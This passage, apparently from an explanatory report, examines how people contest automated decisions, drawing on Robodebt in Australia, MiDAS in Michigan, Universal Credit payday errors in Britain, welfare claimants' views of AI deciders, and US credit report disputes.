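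Lima and colleagues suggest that two paragraphs about prejudiced employers made the algorithm look better by comparison. They cite similar evidence from *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (Pethig and Kroenung, 2022) that women were relatively more supportive of algorithms in hiring when the alternative was evaluation by men. Perhaps, instead, only white participants needed reminding of discrimination. The paragraphs did not change how strongly either group believed that racial injustice exists, so they probably didn't work by teaching people about it.

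If the comparison explains the result, telling people about past injustice may not help them contest automated decisions. A Black applicant who has met prejudiced managers has good reason to hope that software will be better, and a leaflet about such managers may strengthen that hope, even when the software was trained on those managers' decisions.

### Judging someone else's refusal

Most of these participants read stories about other people. Lee chose third-person stories because they reduce the pressure to give socially acceptable answers, and cites research suggesting that people behave in real life much as they do in such experiments. This is a fair defence of using the method to study what people think of algorithms, but a weaker one for using it to predict who will contest a decision, because the stories leave out most of what makes contesting hard.

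Participants learn from the stories who made the decision, and from some of them that it was discriminatory. Ruth got only a message that her application was unsuccessful. An experiment that reveals the wrong at the start can show whom people blame once they know about it, but not whether they would have noticed it themselves.

People who read a story about a decision also risk nothing by rating it "very unfair." Wang and colleagues came closest to testing a real loss, and they found that the worker's own result affected how fair the decision seemed more than twice as much as bias against whole groups did. People judging somebody else's refusal have no result of their own, so their answers can't reflect what may be the strongest influence on perceived fairness.

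Fairness ratings are somewhat related to what people say they would do. In one study cited by Lima and colleagues, people who thought a hiring algorithm was fairer were less likely to pursue legal action against the company. In another, people who thought an algorithm was less fair intended more strongly to protest against it.

Finally, the wrongs in these stories were mostly bias or bad forecasts. A missing zero on a payslip is easier to blame on a person, because somebody typed the figure. Ruth might be quite angry with that person if she knew this, but the bank didn't mention it in its message.

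## False debts and fraud accusations: Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan

People wrongly accused through Robodebt and MiDAS had money to lose and could, at least in theory, contest the decision. The Australian government used Robodebt to recover welfare payments, and the state of Michigan used MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. Both programs were fairly simple. They compared two sets of income records and spread a person's earnings evenly over a period, even if the person had worked for only part of it.

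According to *Distress amplification* (2023), a study by the Australian think tank Per Capita, the nickname "Robodebt" may mislead people by suggesting an advanced machine rather than a set of fixed rules. People who imagine an advanced machine may not suspect that the system simply divided a year's wages by 26.

### How averaging produced a debt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, heard 115 witnesses, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of its findings. People on Australian benefits reported their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the government's benefits office, and the law based their benefit on what they earned in that fortnight. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each person, often only as a total for the year. The Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, had compared the two records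 for years. When they differed, staff checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year this way.

Under Robodebt, the department stopped checking first. It ran pilots in 2015, launched the full online system in September 2016, and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, describes the calculation. The software took a person's income for the year from the tax office, divided it equally among the fortnights, and compared each share with what the person had reported for that fortnight. If the share was larger, the department asked the person to show that she hadn't under-reported her earnings, and demanded the money back if she did not.

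Suppose Gary earns $1,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year. He then loses his job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, truthfully reporting that he earns nothing. His employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns $500 of income to every fortnight, including those when he was out of work.

Under a simplified rule, people can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Someone earning $500 would lose (500 − 100) ÷ 2 = $200. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid Gary by $2,600, although he owes nothing. The department also added a 10% penalty to these debts, which would bring his bill to $2,860.

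If Gary had earned $500 every fortnight of the year, averaging would have given the right answer. It gives wrong answers for people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits. The rule was at fault, because the software used an average when the law required Gary's actual income for each fortnight.

### The letter

The first letter directed people to a website where they could confirm or correct their employer's figures. Staff had left out the phone number of the team responsible so that people would have to respond online. Recipients might have to prove earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some recipients had worked for employers that had since gone out of business. Others were on bad terms with a former boss or were embarrassed to admit that they had been on benefits.

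Agreeing with the figures was no safer. Gary might log in, see the warehouse's name and the sum of $13,000, and confirm both because both are right. The royal commission found that people did this without any warning that the department would then average the sum and bill them. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, a law review article on fraud detection algorithms, cites research showing that some people clicked "next" without realising this counted as an admission. Gary's mental model of the website was sensible. He thought the department wanted to know what he had earned that year, and he expected a true answer to keep him out of trouble.

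Many people never answered the department, which wrote to old addresses and to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked. Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those subject to the online system. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so recipients had to guess how it worked.

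### Believing that the government must be right

Most of what we know about these guesses comes from testimony. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten interview on RN Drive with Glen Bartholomew*, a radio transcript, a father called Mike describes finding a Robodebt notice for $24,000 addressed to his son, who had died. Mike assumed that the debt was valid, though his son owed none of it. His son had owed money to other people, so Mike wrote to Centrelink to ask whether he should pay this debt too. He suspects that his son's drug use had led him to believe the notice as well. Someone who remembers a few bad years poorly would have little basis for disputing an official figure.

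Politicians and journalists gave people further reason to doubt themselves. In December 2016 the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, said on television, "We will find you, we will track you down", and added that people might end up in prison. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) quotes this as perhaps the most infamous example of how politicians stigmatised people on benefits. Scimex's *From 'cheats' to 'victims'* describes research at the University of New South Wales which found that news reports in 2016 mostly portrayed the recipients as cheats and frauds. By 2023, reporters were calling them victims. It's plausible that the early coverage made recipients search their past for a mistake, but the researchers didn't study the recipients.

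In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available and complied with the law. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which handled benefits policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official there, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. A careful reader of official reports could easily have believed the false folk theory that the government must be right.

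Other recipients knew that the claim was false. *Robodebt* (barnoldlaw, 2022) quotes one from a Senate committee's report. Centrelink staff had wrongly told this person over the phone that their circumstances had changed. "How do you fight that?" the person asked. According to The New Daily (2022), a young woman with a $12,000 debt took her records to a Centrelink office, where staff told her that they couldn't help and that she should just pay. She had noticed the error, blamed the government and made her claim, so a better theory of the software would hardly have helped her.

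Per Capita analysed statements from 877 people who had received debt notices. Nearly half of those describing their overall experience reported much higher stress, and many of them were angry too. Unemployed people reacted more negatively than those with jobs. These reactions don't show whom each person blamed, since people can be furious with a government and still suspect that they filled in a form wrongly.

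### Asking for a review, and paying

People could take a Robodebt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could set it aside. The royal commission's overview doesn't give the number who did, but it explains why the number might be low. A person needed the confidence to challenge the debt and some understanding of what had happened, which was virtually impossible to get from the department's documents.

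News that the system made mistakes might have encouraged more people to appeal. The Australian media widely reported demonstrably wrong debts in December 2016 and January 2017. The department opened most of its reviews of people's past income after these stories began, with about 220,000 opened before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, according to figures from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

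Per Capita compared people who received notices before and after 2018, which is the closest thing to a test of whether news coverage helped. The later group was, if anything, less familiar with how to appeal, so there is no sign that two years of coverage had taught people how to challenge a debt. Per Capita calls the difference statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.077, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The comparison also measured whether people were familiar with the appeal process, not whether they used it.

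The Australian government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, or just under $2,000 each. Gilman puts the number who received Robodebt notices at over 526,000, so if the two counts cover the same people, roughly seven in ten had paid something. These figures don't show whether most recipients believed the debt was real.

Many people who paid had little choice. The department deducted the money from their current benefits and could take their tax refunds. The New Daily's *Robodebt victims urge action on royal commission report* (2023) reports that a debt collection agency took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. The government paid three such agencies $11.6 million between 2015 and 2021. They earned a commission on the money they recovered, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*. Centrelink staff also told people to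 borrow the money or put the debt on a credit card. Payment under these conditions doesn't show whether someone believed the notice.

### Two court cases end the averaging

Some people did appeal and win. Terry Carney, a law professor then on the tribunal, made his first ruling on Robodebt in March 2017, according to The Canberra Times. He thought the legal question was simple. Several tribunal decisions set debts aside because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned in a particular fortnight.

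The department applied each tribunal decision only to the person concerned and kept averaging income for everyone else. It could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, but that would have put the whole scheme at risk. The tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions, so other people who got the same letter didn't see the arguments that had won.

Madeleine Masterton, a client of the publicly funded service Victoria Legal Aid, was one of two people who went to the Federal Court in 2019. In March, government lawyers advised the department that averaging couldn't establish her debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without having to defend averaging in court. This reversed the decision against Masterton but didn't help other recipients.

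The department also asked the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, for advice. He advised in September that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady amount. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income was not enough. On 19 November 2019 the responsible minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone. The royal commission credits these two cases with changing the government's position. The class action began on the day of the announcement, and the prospect of losing it led the government to promise refunds in May 2020. The government also wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion.

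### Compensation up to 2026

Refunds returned what people had paid but didn't compensate them for years without the money. The first class action settlement added about $112 million, which the government distributed in 2022. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* compares these payments to the interest people could have earned. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than $300, and a quarter got less than $50.

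The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. The government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People had to register by 6 March 2026 to get a share. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who missed the deadline would get nothing.

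About 125,000 people registered for the new settlement, SBS News reported. Around 400,000 had shared the first, but the eligible groups may differ, so the gap of 275,000 may include people who couldn't claim. But some notices about the new settlement went to the government's online inboxes, which former claimants had failed to check the first time. The lawyers expected to start paying before the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

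Reforms that would help people contest a debt have been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a clear path to review, plain explanations of automated decisions on departments' websites, and a pause in debt collection during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it. The government accepted every recommendation at least in principle. In Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on*, the Australian Council of Social Service, a welfare group, said that Centrelink was still recovering debts by default while they were under review. People who dispute a debt may therefore have to live on less while they wait.

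The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson and one other official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people. It didn't refer either official for prosecution, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. In a separate matter, more than 50,000 people whose benefits were unlawfully suspended also have to apply for compensation. The government invited them to do so in October 2026, as reported in Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

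### How MiDAS inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in 2013 at a cost of $47 million. It also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Between October 2013 and August 2015 the agency accused over 40,000 people of fraud. Gilman's account of how this happened draws largely on a 2019 federal appeals court ruling, which in part quotes the claimants' complaint.

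MiDAS averaged a person's earnings for a quarter over all of its weeks. If someone worked for the first six weeks, then claimed benefits and truthfully reported no earnings for the rest, MiDAS would assign them wages in those later weeks, and they would appear to be hiding income. The records were also faulty, because the agency had transferred old data inaccurately and MiDAS didn't take in some recent paper documents.

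Centrelink would have billed Gary for a debt, but MiDAS posted a questionnaire to his online account and gave him ten days to respond. If he didn't respond, or answered yes to one of the questions, the software marked his case as fraud. Nobody at the agency considered whether he had meant to deceive anyone or had just made a mistake.

MiDAS searched up to six years of past claims, and people who had long since found work had no reason to log in to their accounts. The agency didn't email, write or phone to tell them to check. After a finding of fraud, it sent letters that didn't explain the factual basis, often to the wrong address, and sometimes it sent no letter at all. The vast majority of people learned of the finding only after the 30-day appeal period had ended. The agency also left over 90% of calls to its help line unanswered.

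The agency demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. Many people faced penalties of $10,000 to $50,000, and the state seized tax refunds and part of their wages to collect them. People who had missed the letters may have first noticed something was wrong when their pay cheques shrank.

### The 93% error rate

A 2016 audit of more than 22,000 of the fraud findings found that 93% did not involve fraud. Gilman attributes the audit to the agency, while the court ruling she quotes attributes it to the state's Auditor General. This error rate covers only the cases the auditors reviewed, and the rate among the remaining accusations could have been higher or lower. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have owed money because they had been overpaid through an honest mistake.

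Gilman doesn't give the number of people who appealed, but the missed deadlines must have reduced it. The administrative judges who heard the cases were scathing. One wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable" if the matter weren't so serious. By 2014 they had decided enough cases to alert the agency to the problem, but the agency continued until 2015, when it faced a federal class action, pressure from the federal government and heavy press coverage.

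Michigan had reversed 44,000 fraud cases by August 2017, according to a local news report cited by Gilman. Few of these reversals can have come from individual appeals, since most people had missed the deadline. The state had gone back over its own findings, so the number of reversals is not evidence that claimants were unusually good at contesting decisions.

In 2017 the agency settled a lawsuit by agreeing to have a person review every allegation of fraud, and the state legislature required human involvement. The state also refunded $20.8 million. Other cases took much longer. One class action ended in 2024 with $20 million for people wrongly accused, and in another, two of the private contractors paid a total of $180,000. A further $55 million settlement covered people who had to repay benefits before the agency had resolved their appeals. It was still awaiting final approval in April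 2025. Claimants have also accused the state of breaking the 2017 agreement.

### Where people dropped out

In Michigan, most people who didn't contest a fraud accusation seem not to have known about it, so they couldn't form a folk theory about it. A letter to the right address would have helped people with dormant accounts more than any explanation of the software, because they would have missed the deadline even if they had understood income averaging.

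Once people did find out, many had no trouble blaming the agency. Shocked callers flooded legal aid offices soon after MiDAS began. This may be because a fraud accusation is about intent, and people generally know whether they meant to lie. Gary can't be nearly so sure whether Centrelink overpaid him by $2,600 four years ago. (The callers had already decided to seek help, of course, and others may have stayed at home believing that they had done something wrong.)

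Robodebt notices reached more of their intended recipients than Michigan's did, and the main difficulty was blaming, or working out who was at fault. Unlike people on Britain's Universal Credit, who get a new calculation every month, Robodebt recipients had to judge a single demand about wages from years before. The difference from Michigan was still one of degree, since well over half of the people in the Australian pilots never made contact, and some later recipients first heard of their debts from a debt collector.

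A correct theory of the software would not have been enough either. Suppose a friend tells Gary that the department averaged his wages. He now knows that the debt is false, but the department still wants payslips, the warehouse has closed, and Centrelink is taking money out of his benefit while he looks for them. He also needs to know that the law doesn't allow the department to prove a debt with an average, which very few people would work out from a debt notice. If he knew that, he could go to the tribunal without any payslips and have a good chance of winning.

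Fear also kept people away from the agencies. One recipient told The Canberra Times that they had spent hours on the phone to Centrelink and felt the dispute would end in court. Some people refused to deal with Centrelink again even when they were entitled to benefits. Better information might have calmed some of them, but they had reason to be afraid, because a minister had threatened prison on national television. In Michigan, the state filed criminal charges against 186 people accused of fraud and later dropped the charges.

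## Universal Credit in Britain: claimants and a benefit calculated by computer

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The payment is recalculated every month, so claimants have far more chances than Robodebt recipients did to notice that something is wrong and work out why. Universal Credit replaced six older benefits, and 8.4 million people were on it in January 2026, according to *Universal Credit statistics, 29 April 2013 to 8 January 2026* (2026). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it mostly online. Claimants use a web account with a "journal" to exchange messages with staff and see how much they will be paid.

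### From payslip to award

Employers tell the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), what they pay each worker. The DWP collects this information daily, and its software uses the figures to calculate an award for each "assessment period". A period lasts one month and starts on the same day of the month as the person's first claim, so someone who claimed on 25 March has periods running from the 25th of one month to the 24th of the next.

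The software starts with the most the household could receive, which depends on things like children, rent and disability. It then takes off a share of any earnings. Parents and people whose health limits their work can first earn a certain amount, called the work allowance, without losing anything. In 2018 the software took off 63% of earnings above the allowance:

Award = maximum − 0.63 × (earnings − work allowance)

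The software normally determines how much money a working claimant gets without an official checking the sum, so it makes an automated decision, though a simple one. *Precarious Experiences* (Watson, Parnaby and Kharrufa, 2024) says that automated decision-making plays no part in Universal Credit except in preventing fraud, but the term may refer there to something more sophisticated than this formula.

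### Two paydays in one period

Danielle Johnson worked as a school dinner lady and earned £472 a month, paid on the last working day of the month. She had claimed Universal Credit on 31 August 2017, so her assessment periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-last day of the next.

In 2018 her February pay arrived on 28 February and her March pay on 29 March, because the 30th was Good Friday and the 31st was a Saturday. Both paydays fell in the period from 28 February to 30 March, leaving none in the next. The software therefore calculated her benefit as if her wages had doubled in one period and fallen to zero in the next.

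Johnson's work allowance was £192. With one payday in each period, the software would have taken off 0.63 × (£472 − £192) = £176.40 twice, or £352.80. With both paydays in one period, it took off 0.63 × (£944 − £192) = £473.76 in that period and nothing in the next. She lost about £121 because she could use one work allowance instead of two.

In four periods in 2018 she had no wages to set an allowance against, so she lost about £484 that year, close to the £500 she mentioned in her evidence. Meers's comment on the case, *Fatally upsetting the computer*, puts the yearly loss at £1,168, which is four allowances at the higher 2020 rate of £292. But a claimant lost only 63p of benefit for each pound of allowance lost, so the cash loss would have been about £736.

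Johnson's award also swung between about £480 and over £900. Another claimant, Claire Woods, got £65 for one assessment period and £1,281 for another, and had to use food banks. Woods correctly believed that the dates of her assessment periods were the cause. Her sister, whose periods started on the 15th, didn't have the problem. Woods closed her claim, planning to open a new one with better dates, but the DWP gave her the old dates again under its rules because less than six months had passed.

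The DWP suggested that claimants ask their employers to change the payday. Two tried, and their employers refused. Woods turned down a promotion and put off a career in the National Health Service, which also pays on the last working day. She took jobs at a livestock auction and a café, where the paydays worked with the software. This was an extreme form of recourse, since she rearranged her working life to fit a calculation that should have changed instead.

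Johnson, Woods and two other single mothers went to court in 2018. The High Court ruled that the DWP had misread its own regulations and should have matched wages to the month in which people earned them. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020). It held that the regulations did require the DWP to count whatever pay arrived in the period, so the computer had applied the rule correctly. But it also held that the rule was unlawful, because no reasonable minister would have refused to make an exception for people in this position, of whom there were possibly 85,000.

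The DWP had accepted that the effect was arbitrary. It argued in its defence that an automated system needs simple inputs, that rebuilding the calculator would cost at least £7.35 million, and that correcting a case by hand would take an hour and a half. Lady Justice Rose replied that weekends and bank holidays are predictable for decades ahead, and wrote, "I cannot accept that the programme cannot be modified".

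Under rules that took effect on 16 November 2020, the DWP can assign one of two monthly wages to a different period, as Osborne explains in *UC and ‘double payment’ of wages*. When an MP asked about compensation for earlier losses, the minister answered by describing how the rules would treat future cases, according to Streetguide's *Parliamentary Written Question* (2020). One claimant had more success by appealing to the Upper Tribunal, where the judge in *JN v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2023) set aside four of the DWP's decisions from 2020 and told it to remake them lawfully.

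The new rules are for people paid monthly. Someone paid every four weeks still has two paydays in one period once a year, according to the government's guidance, *Universal Credit and earnings*. Under the guidance, claimants should also report an award that looks too high or too low, so they still have to notice the problem themselves. The software now deducts 55p for each pound earned above the allowance. The RCN, the nurses' union, calculates that losing one allowance in 2026/27 can cost a claimant up to £234.85, or up to £390.50 for those who get no help with housing costs.

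### What claimants think the computer and the staff can do

In *Universal Credit*, Bennett, Currie and Podoletz (2024) drew on interviews with 44 recipients in Scotland and kept in touch with 25 of them for six to twelve months. Most of those with jobs said they didn't understand how their payment was worked out. One participant, Alex, was losing £14.12 a month to deductions and still didn't know why after asking a member of staff. This confusion may be common, since 47% of households on Universal Credit had deductions in May 2026 (*Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026*).

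Bennett and colleagues sorted the burdens claimants described into time, money and emotion. Claimants spent hours finding out how the calculation worked, some using Facebook groups or calculators on independent websites. Fiona, whose employer paid her every four weeks, didn't realise she would have to cover her own rent in the month with two paydays, and ended up £600 in arrears. Others were anxious because they could see how much they would get only five or six days before the payment arrived.

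The researchers were studying burdens rather than folk theories, but their interviewees expressed several beliefs about the software. Pete thought the monthly calculation was a great idea because it responds to what is happening now, whereas the old tax credits relied on estimates. Senior DWP officials held much the same view in interviews for the Administrative Fairness Lab's *Administrative Fairness in the Digital Welfare State* (2024). They saw HMRC data as a way to make awards accurate and spare claimants from reporting their pay.

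This theory works as long as the employer reports the right amount at the right time. Tess's employer reported nothing one month and double the next. She contacted her company, the DWP and HMRC, but couldn't get her award recalculated. A DWP worker then phoned to ask why her pay had dropped. It was the third time an employer's mistake had reduced her benefit, and she felt there was nothing she could do.

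Tess knew what had gone wrong and whose mistake it was. She gave up after spending a lot of time on it, which fits the view that effort keeps people from contesting decisions more than mistaken beliefs do. But her experience also led her to believe that complaining is useless, and she may act on that belief next time even if the process has improved.

Amy noticed that her account showed no earnings for a month in which she had worked. The error was in her favour, so she put the extra money aside to pay back. The DWP wouldn't consider her payslips and told her to wait for HMRC to update its figures. The regulations, which the Court of Appeal quotes, allow the DWP to disregard HMRC's figures when they are wrong and to decide on other evidence, though they don't oblige it to do so in every case. But anyone told what Amy was told will probably conclude that staff can't overrule the data, so claimants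 can evidently pick up a misleading theory from the DWP's own staff.

Other claimants think staff could help but don't want to. Watson and colleagues, at Newcastle University, interviewed 11 people who claimed online and surveyed another 66. Some suspected that staff were trying to save public money, or that the system was set up to stop people getting paid. Others thought the staff didn't know what they were doing. A claimant who thinks staff are powerless would have no reason to argue with them, but one who thinks they are hostile might argue and keep careful records.

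Several people in the Newcastle study valued the journal because staff couldn't later deny what they had written there. Welfare advisers were more suspicious. One told the Administrative Fairness Lab that the DWP sometimes changes past statements in the journal after making a decision, and advisers recommended taking screenshots.

Claimants in the Newcastle study also feared being sanctioned for replying too late. A sanction is a cut in benefit for failing to meet a condition such as attending an appointment. Some thought they might lose their existing claim over a mistake on a form, and others feared that the DWP would use their data to investigate them. Watson and colleagues left identifying labels off their quotations because participants worried that taking part might be held against them. People this cautious with university researchers may well be more cautious about telling the DWP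 that it is wrong.

Some claimants contested decisions anyway. One said that the DWP "just backed down" when it received notice of an appeal, and another had a sanction removed after two weeks. The claimants reported these reversals themselves, and the study didn't count how often they happened.

The Administrative Fairness Lab interviewed 12 officials, 19 advisers and 19 claimants about what makes the Universal Credit process acceptable. The officials saw Universal Credit as a service that should be clear, quick and easy to use. Advisers cared most about whether people got what the law entitled them to. Claimants saw Universal Credit as a relationship with the state. They wanted staff to treat them with respect, and took slow replies as a sign that they didn't matter to the staff.

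This could lead someone who feels insulted by a blunt message to complain about the message, whereas an adviser would look for a mistake in the award. But advisers couldn't always find a mistake either, and one said you often couldn't tell from a DWP decision where the problem was.

All three research groups recruited small samples through charities, posters, social media and a paid survey site. The interviews show that these beliefs exist, but not how common they are among 8.4 million people.

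### Appeals, and the decisions nobody challenges

A claimant who disagrees with a decision must first ask the DWP to look at it again, which it calls a mandatory reconsideration. LITRG's *Challenging a universal credit decision* advises starting within a month. If the DWP doesn't change its mind, the claimant can appeal to an independent tribunal.

However, people who report wrong pay data often end up in a separate dispute process. According to Bennett and colleagues, this takes around two months and has no basis in law, so the DWP has no legal deadline to meet. Someone in Amy's position could easily believe she had begun an appeal when legally she hadn't.

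At the end of October 2025, 61,000 Universal Credit reconsiderations were awaiting a decision, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2025). One claim can account for several of them. The tribunal figures cover all benefits. From January to March 2026, people lodged 45,000 appeals, 32% more than a year earlier, and the wait was about eight months, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*. The tribunals closed 28,000 cases, 59% of them at a hearing, and claimants won 60% of those hearings. The official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that they won 58% in the previous quarter.

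So claimants won about 10,000 hearings in three months. The DWP may have conceded some of the cases that closed without a hearing, as it did for the person in the Newcastle study. The 60% is also weak evidence about Universal Credit in particular, since 61% of the new appeals concerned personal independence payment, a disability benefit. In Northern Ireland, Universal Credit appeals succeeded 61.4% of the time in 2025–26 when the claimant had a representative present, according to Law Centre NI's *Social security appeal statistics 2025-26*.

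A 60% success rate on appeal covers only the decisions that claimants appealed, so we can't work out the DWP's overall error rate from it. Suppose the DWP makes 10,000 decisions, and claimants appeal 100 of them and win 60. If the tribunal judged these cases correctly, at least 60 decisions were wrong. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from 0.6%, if the other 9,900 decisions were all right, to 99.6%, if they were all wrong.

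*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) quotes a DWP annual report on claims that officials gave an "enhanced" check. Officials checked 146,000 claims this way and changed the award in 87,000 of them, which is also 60%. This doesn't mean that 60% of all claims were wrong, because officials presumably picked claims that looked suspicious, much as people who appeal select their own cases.

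This selection can hide errors as well as exaggerate them. People with payslips and a clear mistake are more likely to appeal, which raises the success rate. But people who are afraid of the DWP, or who think the computer can't be overruled, may never appeal even if their cases are equally good. People like Amy, whom the software overpays, have nothing to gain from an appeal. IFS's *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026) points out that compulsory reconsideration also reduces the number of cases that reach a tribunal. Some claimants will have got their money before that stage, and others will have given up.

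To estimate the error rate, someone would have to check a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody had challenged. Even this could miss an error in the rules themselves. Before the Johnson case, an auditor who compared her awards with the regulations would have marked them all correct.

### Faster decisions in exchange for more mistakes

Governments often defend automation by saying that it gets money to people sooner. Dong and colleagues tested how many extra mistakes people would accept in exchange for faster payments, in three studies with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain. The studies measured whether people would prefer an AI program or a public servant to handle a welfare application.

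The first study asked 987 Americans whether they would prefer a public servant or an AI to decide applications for benefits. The sample was roughly representative in age, sex and ethnicity, and about a fifth were receiving benefits. The public servant would take eight weeks to decide. The AI would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more applications. Participants rated each combination of speed and error from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). On average, they would accept an increase of 2.4 percentage points in wrongful rejections to shorten the wait by a week.

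The second study asked 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, and nearly half of them were claiming it. For these respondents, getting a decision a week sooner made up for a rise of five percentage points in mistakes. When the AI was no faster than the public servant and made no more mistakes, they slightly preferred the public servant, with an average rating of 45.4.

Claimants were slightly less willing than others to let AI decide, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale in the American study and 5.7 in the British one. Dong and colleagues also asked some participants to answer as the other group would. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain, even though the British participants earned 3p for each guess that came within five points. British claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9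 points, which could be chance. Non-claimants who knew a claimant or had once claimed benefits themselves showed no sign of guessing better.

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs, with no option to choose a human. Claimants and non-claimants cared about wrongful rejections to a similar degree, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Officials who assumed that people who need the money are the most impatient, or who relied on a survey of the general public, would probably build a faster and less accurate system than claimants want.

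In the British study, the researchers told some participants that claimants could appeal the AI's decision to a public servant. Participants believed this, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether they preferred the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), a press release about the research, however, describes a slight increase in trust.

The study doesn't explain why. Perhaps participants disliked the idea of a machine deciding, whatever happened afterwards. They may also have doubted that an appeal would be worth the trouble, which would be reasonable when the AI saved them three weeks at most and the wait for a tribunal hearing can be eight months. Since nobody in the study had lost money, it can't show how many would have appealed.

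## Credit reports in the United States and instant loan apps in India

A lender in the United States may refuse someone a loan because of a mistake in the records of a company that person has never dealt with. American law gives applicants a way to find such mistakes, but they have to start the search themselves.

### From an unpaid bill to a refusal

Three companies known as credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on about 200 million Americans. The Federal Trade Commission's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2012) describes how they compile these files. Roughly 30,000 lenders, debt collectors and other organisations send the bureaus records of who owes what and who has paid late. A bureau matches each record to a person by name, address, birth date and Social Security number. It may accept a record with the wrong Social Security number if the other details fit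 well enough.

A credit report is a copy of the person's file, and a credit score is a number calculated from it to predict whether they will repay. *Addressing the Challenges of Credit Reporting* (Lux, Mistry and Zoltak, 2025) gives the weights for the best-known score, FICO, which runs from 300 to 850. Payment history counts for 35%, the amount owed for 30%, the length of the credit history for 15%, and the types of credit used and new borrowing for 10% each. A rival score, VantageScore, uses different weights, and borrowers can't tell which version a lender will use. The lender makes the decision, often by combining the report with its own model.

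Suppose a debt collector reports another woman's medical bill and a credit bureau puts it in Ruth's file. Her score falls, and the lender's software correctly applies its rule to false information. In Ruth's actual case, the missing zero was in the bank's record of her income. Credit reports don't list income, so if she lived in Ohio and read all three of hers, she wouldn't find the mistake.

A lender that refuses someone because of her credit report must send her an adverse action notice. As the FTC told a Senate committee, the notice explains that she can get a free copy of the report from the bureau that supplied it and dispute anything inaccurate. She has 60 days to ask for the copy. If she finds a mistake, she tells the bureau which item is wrong and why, preferably with documents. The bureau then has 30 days to reinvestigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information. It passes her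 evidence to the organisation that supplied the record, which has to check it. The bureau deletes anything that is wrong or that nobody can verify. If she and the bureau still disagree, she can add her own version of events to the file.

A successful dispute corrects the credit report but doesn't reverse the refusal, so the applicant still has to go back to the lender. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has argued that bureaus and lenders handle disputes so automatically that some errors can't be effectively disputed.

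### Reasons for a refusal by AI

A second law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were refused. A reason such as "income too low for this loan" would prompt Ruth to check her payslip. This law applies only to creditors, while the duty to send a notice about a credit report also covers employers, landlords and insurers (Federal Register, 2024).

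In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, published *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*, guidance on how the duty to give reasons applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular among the many documents that the regulator withdrew on 12 May 2025. According to the law firm WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, the withdrawn documents included several on refusals by AI and several on the duty to investigate disputed information.

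A lender that uses AI still has to give reasons, because withdrawing the guidance didn't repeal the law. But lenders and borrowers no longer have the regulator's official reading of what counts as a proper reason, so a borrower who gets a vague one has less to cite when she objects.

### How often reports are wrong, and who disputes them

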